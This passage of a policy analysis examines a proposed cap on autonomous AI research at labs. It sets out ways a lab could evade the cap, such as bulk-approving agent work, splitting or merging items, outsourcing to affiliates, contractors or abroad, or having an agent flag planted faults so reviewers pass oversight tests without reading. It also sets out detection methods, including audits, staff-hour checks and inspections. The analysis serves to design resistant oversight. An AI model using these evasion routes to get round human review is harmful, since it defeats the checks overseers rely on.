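The simplest defence is a minimum review time. If no approval shorter than ten minutes counted, the fictional lab's 200 extra approvals would need at least 33 hours on screen instead of 100 minutes. A one-minute minimum would have disqualified nearly all of the 1.2-second refusals at Cigna, if the reported average is typical. But software can record only how long a window was open, so a reviewer could open 20 items at once and leave the desk. The regulator could forbid overlapping reviews and compare the claimed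 time with staff hours, but neither check would show whether the reviewer was reading. A fixed minimum would also be too long for a one-line correction and too short for a new training method.

A limit on how many items each person may approve would prevent one researcher from approving 121,000 items, but it would do less at a lab with a large staff. If 300 researchers shared the fictional lab's 200 extra approvals, most would approve one item each and nobody would come near a sensible limit. A quota for rejections would be worse, because the lab could have its agents insert spelling mistakes for reviewers to find.

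The regulator or an outside tester can measure attention more directly by planting faults in some of the work and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its dangerous commands. Suppose careful reviewers would catch 70% of the planted faults and people approving in bulk would catch 10%. If passing required catching at least 10 of 20 faults, careful reviewers would fail only about 2% of the time, and bulk approvers would pass less than once in 10,000 tests.

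The tester would not know the 70% in advance and would have to measure it by giving the same faults to reviewers with enough time. The faults would have to resemble mistakes that agents really make. The tester would also need control over what happens after approval, to keep missed faults out of the lab's real code. A lab could also have another agent search every change for planted faults before a person saw it. The reviewer could then pass the test by rejecting whatever the agent had marked, without reading anything. To prevent this, the tester could give some of the work to reviewers on a computer without AI tools, but the reviewers would then know that it was a test.

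### Asking researchers to explain the work

*Comprehension Audits* proposes testing what people understand about the work instead of measuring how long they looked at it. Auditors with long-term access to the lab choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, and study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible. If they then decide that the evidence of human engagement is good enough, they may skip the audit and write a short report explaining why. They must hold the audit if they selected the contribution at random.

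Otherwise they call the responsible researchers, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a doctoral oral exam. The researchers have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions on each important point. They need to understand the design, code and process deeply, but the standard for the results is lower. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts in the field often can't.

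One of the paper's invented examples shows why this could catch problems that approval records miss. A team's system runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model. People reviewed every pull request at a normal speed. In the meeting, the team leader says the system leaves out any run that stops early. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails despite its perfect review records.

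The auditors can award three grades:

| Grade | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team shows adequate understanding of everything the auditors examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or someone with the knowledge has recently left | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a significant gap in an important part of the work | The lab pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team fixes the problem |

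If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the lab has to hold the work back as though it had failed. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the lab may have to withdraw earlier releases. Researchers can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, so that people have less reason to bluff.

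How many audits are enough depends on how common failures are. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits all miss the problem is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability d of finding at least one failure, the auditors therefore need

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up. With a failure rate of 25% and a wanted detection rate of 99%, this is ln(0.01)/ln(0.75), or 16.01, so 17 audits are enough. The same formula gives the other sample sizes in the paper:

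| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

After the bulk approval, 200 of the fictional lab's 600 supposedly reviewed items are unread. If each item were a separate contribution and every unread one would fail an audit, 12 audits would almost certainly find one. Twelve would also be enough for a lab with 60,000 reviewed items and the same failure rate, because the number doesn't depend on the lab's size. But if the lab had approved only 30 of the 600 without reading them, auditors would need 90 audits to be as sure of finding one.

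Finding one failure also reveals little about how many there are. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding at least one. The audits don't measure the share of work done autonomously either, because a researcher might thoroughly understand an experiment without having checked every item in it, or might have reviewed the code carefully in March and forgotten the details by June. A regulator could use a failure as a reason to examine the lab's approvals, but not as proof that its 40% figure was false.

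Researchers could also cram. An agent can write a clear briefing on a project in minutes, and someone who had never read the code might learn enough to get through a meeting two days later. The short notice, the unannounced preparation and the follow-up questions are meant to make this harder. Auditors would also look for evidence that researchers understood the work when the team approved it, and could fail answers that seem rehearsed. Rehearsal would be hard to judge, because a nervous researcher who prepared honestly may sound rehearsed too. Unlike bulk approval, cramming at least leaves someone who understands the work.

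The auditors may have their own reasons to be lenient. Internal auditors could face pressure to clear a release on time, while outside auditors may depend on the lab for income or continued access. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and they have only a few leading labs to work with. The paper's strongest remedy is to make external audits compulsory and prevent the lab from choosing its auditor. A review board would also watch for falling standards.

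No lab has tried any of this. *Comprehension Audits* calls its own grading criteria immature and proposes a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, not counting their initial training, and 150 hours of the lab's. At about 45 hours of auditors' time each, the 12 audits at the fictional lab would take around 545 hours, well over twice as long as reviewing the 200 items properly. A much larger lab could justify the time more easily. The pilot would show how long the audits take and whether two auditors give the same grades. If it found no gaps in the researchers' understanding, however, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits had missed them.

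## How could work be moved to affiliates, contractors or other countries?

A company that splits, relabels or rubber-stamps its work still has every item in its own records, where an auditor might find it, but it may have nothing to record when someone else does the work. If the fictional lab sends 334 of its 600 autonomous items to a company outside the perimeter, it reports 266/666, or 39.9%, the same share as if it had dropped them. The research continues and the lab still gets the results, so the true share, counting the moved items, is still 60%.

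To meet a cap of c, a lab with A autonomous items and H others has to move at least

(A − c(A + H)) / (1 − c)

items. The top line is the number it would have to relabel, and dividing by 1 − c allows for the smaller total. A lab whose agents did 900 of 1,000 items alone would have to move 834 of them, and most of its research would then be happening somewhere else.

A regulator that tracked totals would see the fictional lab's output fall by a third. The lab could say it had cut back to meet the cap, as an honest lab might. That explanation would become harder to believe if the lab's models kept improving as fast as before.

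### Four places to send the work

The simplest option is to move the work to an affiliate in the same country, meaning a company that controls the lab, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. The lab could register a new company, give it accounts for the agents and let it run the overnight experiments on the same chips as before. This would cost little more than the legal fees, and no secrets would leave the group. The move would also be lawful if the rule covered only the company that trains the models.

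A lab can also use a contractor to get autonomous work counted as human work. Suppose it orders a data filter from an outside engineering firm, whose AI agents write it without anyone reading the code. The lab receives an invoice for engineering services and records the filter as human work. It may not know how the contractor did the work, and it has a good reason not to ask. The lab needs to outsource only 200 items this way to bring the autonomous share to 400/1,000, because each item stays in the total but counts as human work.

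The contractor might need only a subscription to a commercial model, but it would have to know what the lab was trying to do. Labs guard that kind of information closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

The lab could also buy training data from an outside firm. The firm could generate synthetic data or run reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model attempts problems and a grader scores the attempts, then send the results to the lab to train on. AI Futures Project identified this loophole in its own proposal to make companies spend a minimum share of their compute on outside customers. Under that proposal, the firm could also be one of the lab's customers, in which case its use of the lab's models would count towards the minimum.

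A lab under an autonomy cap could benefit from buying training data because it would no longer have to record the work of producing it. Its own agents might spend three months inventing geometry problems, attempting them and discarding the wrong solutions. If a seller's agents did this instead, the lab's records would show only the purchase of a file. AI Futures Project points out that a lab could even do without a seller by training on the logs of its customers' ordinary use.

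The most expensive option is to move the work to a site in a country with no cap. The lab would have to copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a foreign data centre, protect them from theft, and find chips, electricity and at least a few staff there.

| Destination | Access to a model | Compute | Secrets at risk | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate at home | The lab's own accounts | The lab's own chips | Few | Company registers, shared staff |
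| Contractor | Often just a subscription | Little for code, more for experiments | The purpose of each task | Invoices, the contractor's agent logs |
| Data seller | A commercial or downloadable model | Potentially a lot, but easy to spread out | What the lab wants its model to learn | Large data purchases |
| Site abroad | A copy of the weights | Enough for whole experiments | The model itself | Chip sales, power use, staff moves |

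### Could a lab hide the computing?

There is a good argument that serious AI research is hard to hide because it needs so many chips. Choussat and Khoja point out that very few companies make advanced chips. Governments could require the main producers to hand over production and sales records, and could then compare the total with the computing power that known projects declare. They could also check satellite images and electricity consumption. A large undeclared cluster would show up as a gap between chips sold and chips accounted for.

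This is a good argument against the possibility of a secret foreign laboratory, which would need thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of power. A lab can also achieve only so much with small experiments elsewhere, because a training method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The lab eventually has to test the method in a big run, probably at home.

However, Choussat and Khoja are concerned with large hidden projects, and a lab doesn't need one to game an autonomy cap. Suppose the 20 largest runs among the fictional lab's 600 autonomous items use 90% of the items' total computing power. The other 580 share the remaining 10%, so 334 average ones would use less than 6%. The lab could keep its big runs in-house, have people review them properly, and move out small experiments and code changes that need no more computing power than an ordinary business customer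 might rent.

A regulator also couldn't use chip records to detect work moved to an affiliate that uses the lab's own data centre. Every chip would still be where the lab says it is, and only the company running agents on it would have changed. To catch this, the regulator would need to know who the work is for.

### Banks that moved assets but kept the risk

Banks faced a similar choice before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb any losses first. Many large banks set up separate entities called conduits, which bought three- to five-year loans and securities with money borrowed from investors for 30 days or less at a time. This kept the assets off the bank's balance sheet, but the bank usually guaranteed that investors would be repaid.

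*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examined all such conduits from 2001 to 2009. With the most common type of guarantee, a bank needed at most a tenth of the capital it would have needed for the same assets on its balance sheet. A bank that had to hold $8 against a $100 loan on its own books had to hold at most 80 cents if the loan was in a conduit. The conduits' short-term borrowing grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

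Then investors became alarmed and stopped renewing their loans. They bore little of the loss, because the conduits had not really moved the risk to them. Only 2.5% of the borrowing outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with the common type of guarantee got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

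Banks might have had other reasons to use conduits, but the researchers found several signs that the capital rules mattered. Among commercial banks with more than $50 billion in assets, those with less equity relative to their assets made more use of the guarantees that saved capital, but not of those that saved none. Growth in the conduits stalled in 2001, when regulators were considering stricter requirements, and picked up after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks in countries such as Spain and Portugal, where the rules gave no relief for these guarantees, did not set up conduits. Those banks may have differed in other ways, but the evidence as a whole is hard to explain without the capital rules.

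A bank's use of these conduits was much more closely related to its equity than to its official capital ratio. Acharya and colleagues conclude that conduits let banks run down their real cushion against losses while the ratio they reported to regulators stayed stable. An AI lab that sent its experiments to an affiliate could similarly open a gap between its counted and true shares, reporting 40% every quarter while depending more and more on work that nobody had checked. Any serious flaw in that work would end up in the lab's own model.

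The comparison is limited because the banks didn't have to hide anything. US regulators knew about the guarantees and made the favourable treatment permanent in 2004. The study shows how much business can move when a rule leaves an attractive loophole, and experience in Spain and Portugal suggests that closing the loophole in advance can work.

### Companies that emitted more abroad

Multinational companies also seem to move sources of pollution to other countries, though this is harder than moving an asset to another set of accounts. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compared companies based in countries with stricter environmental policies to companies based in countries with more lenient ones. It used reports from 1,970 large public companies on how much carbon dioxide they emitted in each country between 2008 and 2015.

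A typical increase in strictness at home (one standard deviation) was associated with 29% lower emissions in the home country and up to 43% higher emissions abroad. These percentages can't be subtracted from each other because they apply to different starting amounts. Overall, emissions were lower by 441,000 tons a year, or 14% of the average company's direct emissions, so the increase abroad offset only part of the reduction at home.

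Including indirect emissions, such as those from outsourced production, halved the overall fall. That figure is uncertain, because only about 40% of the companies reported indirect emissions and they did not all define them in the same way. Still, a regulator enforcing an autonomy cap could similarly overestimate how much autonomous work had stopped if it counted a lab's foreign offices but not its suppliers.

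Ben-David and colleagues also tested whether pollution moved abroad because of strict rules at home or lenient rules elsewhere. Tighter rules at home went with more emissions abroad when they held foreign policies constant, but changes in foreign policies made no detectable difference when they held home policies constant. If AI labs behaved the same way, a cap could drive work abroad even if no other government was trying to attract it.

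The companies reported their own emissions, although the researchers give reasons to think the figures are fairly accurate. AI research is also easier to move abroad than heavy industry, because a lab can send code in seconds while a manufacturer may have to expand a factory. But a lab usually has more reason to worry that a foreign site will leak the secrets of its next product.

### Where present rules draw the line

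Two bodies of US law already address which related companies a rule should cover. One is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. As signed, the law applies its heavier duties to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million. This prevents a lab from staying under the threshold by booking its sales through a sister company.

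But the bill uses affiliates mainly to decide which developers are large. The large developer itself must write and publish a framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. This makes sense in a transparency law, which sets no cap to evade. If a legislature copied the structure for an autonomy cap, it could count the whole group when deciding whether the cap applied, but only the developer's own work items when calculating the share. A developer could then still lower its share to 39.9% by sending 334 items to a sister company.

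US export controls have dealt more directly with evasion through related companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. For years the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could get round this by creating new foreign companies. BIS then had to keep adding names to the list.

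The 2025 rule replaced that approach with an ownership test. Restrictions would automatically apply to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. Two listed companies with 25% each would be enough. A large minority stake or overlapping board membership would be a "red flag" that required the exporter to investigate, but it would not trigger the restrictions.

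The ownership test is not in force as of December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule therefore provides a detailed definition but hardly any evidence of how companies respond to it. BIS also explained why it worried about listed firms creating new companies, but did not estimate how often they had done so.

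Other export rules depend on where a company's parent has its headquarters. The licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau, even if they operate elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026 after confusion in the industry.

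Companies could still use chips in another country over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

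An autonomy cap could borrow both ideas, following the parent company across borders and adding up connected sites. The same November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with a US parent as long as the exporter reports the shipment. A US lab could therefore still build a research cluster in Malaysia, though the government should learn that the chips had gone there.

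Moving the model may attract less attention than moving the chips. The November rule formally removed an export classification for AI model weights. The government had introduced the classification in January 2025 but said in May that year that it would not enforce it. A regulator that wanted to know when a lab copied its model to a foreign site would probably have to make reporting this a requirement of the cap itself.

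### Counting the whole corporate group

A regulator could respond to the affiliate route by counting the work of every company in the group, wherever it is. The fictional lab's 334 items would come back into the count, and the share would return to 600/1,000. This should be easier to enforce than the export rule, because a lab knows which companies it owns and can give the regulator a list, whereas an exporter has to investigate the ownership of a foreign customer that may not want to reveal it.

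If the cap covered only affiliates that a lab owned at least 50% of, the lab could keep 49% of a research company, let a friendly investor hold the rest, and sign a contract that gives the lab all the results. A test based on control would catch more of these arrangements, but regulators would have to study contracts and board seats instead of adding up shares.

Counting the whole group can also make the share less meaningful. Suppose the lab belongs to a large technology company whose other divisions complete 500 AI research items a quarter, all properly reviewed. The group's share is then 600/1,500, or 40%, so the lab would comply without changing anything. An independent lab with the same practices would be 20 points over the cap.

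Requiring both the lab and the group to meet the cap wouldn't solve this, because after the lab sends 334 items to an affiliate, the lab is at 39.9% and the group is still at 40%. The regulator would do better to count only the work in the group that contributes to the lab's models. That brings the total back to 1,000 items and the share to 60%, but someone then has to decide which work contributes. For example, a team improving speech recognition for a phone might also discover a training method that the lab uses six months later.

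### Counting wherever the developer's models work

A regulator could instead count the AI research that the lab's models do for the lab, whoever employs the people involved. This would cover work at affiliates, contractors and foreign sites. If a contractor used the models through the lab's online service, the lab's servers would have a record of the work.

The words "for the lab" are needed to exclude customers' own research. Suppose unrelated customers use the lab's model to complete 5,000 autonomous research items for themselves. Counting those items would raise the lab's share to 5,600/6,000, or 93%, even though the lab had neither ordered nor seen the work. But excluding them requires distinguishing a start-up that is building its own model from a contractor that will send its results to the lab. Their sessions could look identical, so only the contract would show the difference.

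The regulator would also have to distinguish AI research from everything else customers do. AI Futures Project considers a similar problem in its proposal to allow only older models in AI research, and thinks auditors could learn to classify a model's activity with some practice. But doing this outside the lab would mean reading customers' sessions, which would raise objections about privacy and trade secrets, including from companies that compete with the lab.

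The contractor can also use a different model, for example by subscribing to a competitor's service or by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on rented chips. The lab's servers would then have no record of the work. If the downloaded model were much weaker than the lab's own, the quality of the work would be somewhat lower, but writing a data filter or repeating a routine experiment may not need the best model available.

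The rule that doubtful items count as autonomous by default could also apply to contractors' work. Without evidence that humans directed or checked them, the 200 contracted items would count as autonomous, and the lab would again report 60%. Honest contractors would need to keep agent logs and let the regulator see them. Contractors that refused would become less attractive to a lab near its cap, even if they charged less.

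### Barring purchases of AI-generated data

To deal with the data seller, AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on their customers' data or any other internal data saved while serving customers. The group suggests that auditors with extensive access could check compliance, and that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

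One big advantage of a ban over counting is that the auditor only has to ask whether the lab bought a file and whether AI generated it. Nobody has to decide how many work items a file of two million graded attempts contains, or how many of them a person checked.

It may still be unclear whether people or AI produced the data a developer buys. A seller could relabel AI-written problems as human-written after paying people to change a few words in each. Other sellers may employ mathematicians who honestly use AI to draft problems and then correct them. Banning the purchase of their work would exclude data that people had carefully checked, even though an autonomy cap is supposed to encourage such checking. To exempt it, the regulator would have to distinguish autonomous from assisted work, as it must under the cap, but at companies it might have no power to inspect.

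The lab could also get much the same thing without buying data. It might buy the program that generates the problems and run it itself, though the regulator could then count the runs. It might pay for a ten-page report with the conclusions of 300 autonomous experiments on which training methods worked best. Or the seller could publish the data for anyone to download after the lab had agreed to pay it for an unrelated service. A ban would have to cover payments in kind and research results as well as data, and each extension would restrict more ordinary business.

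The ban still has some use. Large quantities of training data are expensive to produce, and paying for them leaves records. The lab also has to bring the data into its own systems before training on it, and auditors could ask where each large dataset came from.

### Foreign firms with no ownership tie

These replies are weakest against an independent company abroad. Suppose a foreign firm has no shareholders in common with the lab, runs a downloadable model on its own chips and sells research findings to anyone who pays. Its work would not be included in a group-wide count or in a count based on where the lab's models are used. The ban might not cover it either, because the firm sells findings rather than data. The regulator could require the lab to report buying the findings, but it couldn't compel the firm to reveal how its agents had worked.

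Gaming would be even harder to prove if the lab didn't pay the foreign firm. AI researchers routinely read what others publish, so a lab that learned from the firm's paper would be gaming the cap only if it had secretly arranged for the firm to do the research. This is true even if AI agents did all of that research. The regulator would need evidence of the arrangement, such as a message setting out the research questions in advance.

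Autonomous research could also shift abroad without any lab moving it there. If a cap slowed American labs, uncapped foreign competitors might do a larger share of the world's AI research. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It expects China to slow somewhat too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer American discoveries to copy. These estimates concern a halt in progress, which would have much larger effects than a cap that labs could meet by hiring reviewers.

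Governments have some power over companies they can't inspect. US export controls reach foreign firms with no American owner because those firms want American chips. A government could in principle allow chip sales only to data centres that agreed not to supply autonomous research to capped labs, or require foreign developers to meet the cap before selling their models in its market. IFP recommends that BIS maintain visibility into sales of US chips, which would help with the first condition. Either condition would have little effect on a small firm that already has the chips it needs and doesn't sell models. An agreement between governments could subject that firm to its own cap if the firm's government signed and enforced the agreement.

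## How could a regulator detect gaming or write a rule that resists it?

A regulator can look for gaming by comparing the counted share with other records, especially ones that are hard to fake, because each way of lowering the share leaves some other measure unchanged. For example, relabeling items doesn't increase the hours a lab spends reviewing them, and merging items doesn't reduce the time its agents spend working.

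### Looking for clusters just below the cap

A bunching test checks whether unusually many reported values sit just on the permitted side of a limit. The analyst uses values further away to estimate how many should fall in a narrow band next to the limit, then counts how many do. If the band should hold E values and actually holds B, then, for reasonably large counts,

z = (B − E) / √E

measures how surprising the excess is. A z above 3 rarely arises by chance.

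Suppose a rule limits agents to four hours of unsupervised work, and a lab logs 5,000 runs. The shorter runs suggest that about 100 should last between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours, but 180 do. That is a z-score of 8, so the excess is almost certainly not due to chance. The lab may still have a legitimate reason for it, such as programming its agents to stop just before the limit so that a researcher could check their work. The regulator would have to find out what happened after each stop.

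The test has little power when applied to the counted share, because a cap would cover only a handful of companies. Suppose five labs report figures close to a 40% cap, and each would be equally likely to land just above or just below 40% if there were no cap. All five would land below by chance 3% of the time (1/32), and at least four would do so 19% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the regulator could therefore treat the result as evidence of gaming only if all five landed below. If gaming raised each lab's chance of landing below to three in four, all five would still do so only 24% of the time. Collecting several quarters of reports would help less than it might seem, because a lab that reports 38% in March will probably report something similar in June.

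Even if every test came out positive, the results would show only that labs were responding to the cap. An honest lab has good reason to stop paying for extra reviews once it reaches 39.9%. Economists studying China's research tax break faced the same ambiguity and resolved it by checking whether firms' other expenses fell at the threshold. A regulator would need a similar second quantity to distinguish gaming from honest compliance.

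### Checking claimed reviews against staff hours

The most obvious second quantity is time. After its bulk approval, the fictional lab claims 600 reviews. If a real review takes an hour, 600 reviews should have taken 600 staff hours, but staff logged about 402. They spent 400 hours on the 400 real reviews and 100 minutes on the other 200.

A regulator could use the gap to estimate how many reviews were real. Let N be the number of claimed reviews, T the total time in the logs, t the time a real review takes and s the time a bulk approval takes. The number of real reviews is then

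x = (T − Ns) / (t − s)

In minutes, this is (24,100 − 600 × 0.5)/(60 − 0.5), or 400, which puts the true share at 60%.

The result depends heavily on t. If real reviews at this lab took 45 minutes, the same logs would imply about 535 of them, and at 40 minutes all 600 could be real. The regulator would therefore have to measure t, perhaps by timing capable reviewers on a sample of the lab's items, and allow for a one-line fix taking much less time to review than a new training method.

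A lab could inflate its logged review time by leaving windows open, but its headcount limits how many hours it can plausibly claim. Completing 60,000 hour-long reviews in a quarter would take about 115 people doing nothing else. If a lab with only 80 researchers claimed that many, the claim would be false even if its logs supported it.

The table applies the same check to the other routes, assuming that each original autonomous item takes ten hours of agent time.

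| What the lab does | Counted share | Review hours logged | Minutes per claimed review | Agent hours per autonomous item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properly reviews 200 more items | 40% | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Relabels 200 items | 40% | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Approves 200 items in bulk | 40% | 402 | 40 | 10 |
| Splits 400 reviewed items into 900 | 40% | 400 | 27 | 10 |
| Merges 600 autonomous items into 266 | 39.9% | 400 | 60 | 22.6 |
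| Sends 334 items to an affiliate | 39.9% | 400 | 60 | 10 |

A regulator can detect relabelling, bulk approval and splitting from staff hours, but can detect merging only from the agents' logs. Sending work to an affiliate changes neither ratio, so the regulator would have to count work across the whole corporate group.

### Other measures of automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. They intended the metrics to inform companies and governments, not to enforce a cap, and they warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. They discuss each metric's weaknesses but not how a lab would exploit them under a cap, so the last column below is partly guesswork.

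| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Innocent reason for a change | How a lab might game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Staff write less code and spend more time directing and checking AI | The company changes its priorities | Keep an agent's code open on screen |
| Distribution of compute | Internal agents use more, relative to customers | Customer demand falls | Book agents' research runs as evaluations |
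| Capital share | Compute takes up more of the research budget | A training run gets bigger | Charge compute to another division |
| Permission lists | Agents may take more actions without approval | Agents become more reliable | Write strict rules, then grant exceptions |
| Faults by level of review | More faults in AI work escape notice | Teams define faults differently | Look less hard for faults |

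Chan and colleagues suggest measuring researchers' time with software that classifies what is on each person's screen. This would provide the logs for the staff-hours check, but it would miss time a researcher spends thinking through an experiment on a walk, and it couldn't detect whether someone was reading the screen or just staring at it.

The capital share is the cost of compute divided by all research spending, including salaries. It is easy to calculate from accounts but only loosely related to autonomy. If a lab spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on everything else, its capital share is 70%. An extra training run costing $500 million would raise it to 80%, even if people supervised the run closely. Paying staff another $100 million in bonuses would lower it from 70% to 64%, even if they reviewed no more code than before.

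Counting the faults that reviewers miss comes closer to measuring whether the reviews do any good. Suppose 5% of agents' items contain a serious fault and a careful reviewer catches 70% of them. If the fictional lab's 600 reviews each quarter were all careful, they would miss about 36 faults a year. If 200 of them were bulk approvals that caught nothing, the total would be about 64. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but someone has to find the missed faults afterwards, and the lab would have little reason to look.

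Companies may not want to publish some of these numbers. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and priorities, and they suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting. A regulator enforcing a cap would lose little if the numbers were confidential, since it could make the comparisons itself.

### Who could look inside?

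All these comparisons use the lab's own records, so someone has to check that the records are complete. AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for an auditor, ranging from published information alone, through the company's answers to a list of questions, to employee-level access, a place inside the company, and direct measurement of its computing. With answers alone, the auditor would depend on the lab for nearly every figure in the tables above. With employee-level access, the auditor could search for work the lab had left out.

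Choussat and Khoja call their version whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would work on site, question employees and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on computing use. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use those systems and have AI agents search the recordings for possible violations. They believe inspectors could reliably enforce even a ban on autonomous AI research.

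Screen recordings would be strong evidence of bulk approval, because a video of someone scrolling through 60 changes in half an hour is hard to explain away. But Choussat and Khoja compare breaking the rules under inspection to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That comparison fits a secret training run much better than a ten-line change that a researcher approved without reading. An inspector with complete access could still be unsure how carefully the researcher had reviewed the change.

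Choussat and Khoja's plan would place American and Chinese inspectors in each other's labs, and an obvious objection is that this would expose trade secrets. They answer that the secrets leak anyway, as employees change jobs and spies break into networks. Whether that justifies giving inspectors full access is debatable, but the objection matters less for a national cap, because the inspectors would work for the company's own government.

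Whistleblowers already have inside access, and they are most useful against schemes that involve many people. If 50 employees know that their lab is faking reviews, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only three know, the chance is 6%. Three people might be enough to adjust the instructions of a classifier that labels work as autonomous or assisted. Whistleblowers are also unlikely to report drift, because a reviewer who has gradually started skimming may not realise it.

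Evaluators now get employee-like access to labs only if the labs invite them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members use company equipment inside Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

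Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. A statute could give auditors of an autonomy cap the same security, but finding auditors who understand AI research and have no friends in the industry would be harder.

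### What METR could and could not publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a useful test of what outsiders can learn and then tell the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included training metrics, compute use and the scores of internal models.

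METR was able to publish its main estimate and much about its weaknesses. That estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

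Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. However, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know which parts they are taking on trust. A law could guarantee auditors the right to disclose redactions in this way, and could also let the regulator see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

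The assessment also showed how one company described a result near a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as significant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

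The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and nothing here shows an intention to mislead. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close or how uncertain the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that progress had met the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

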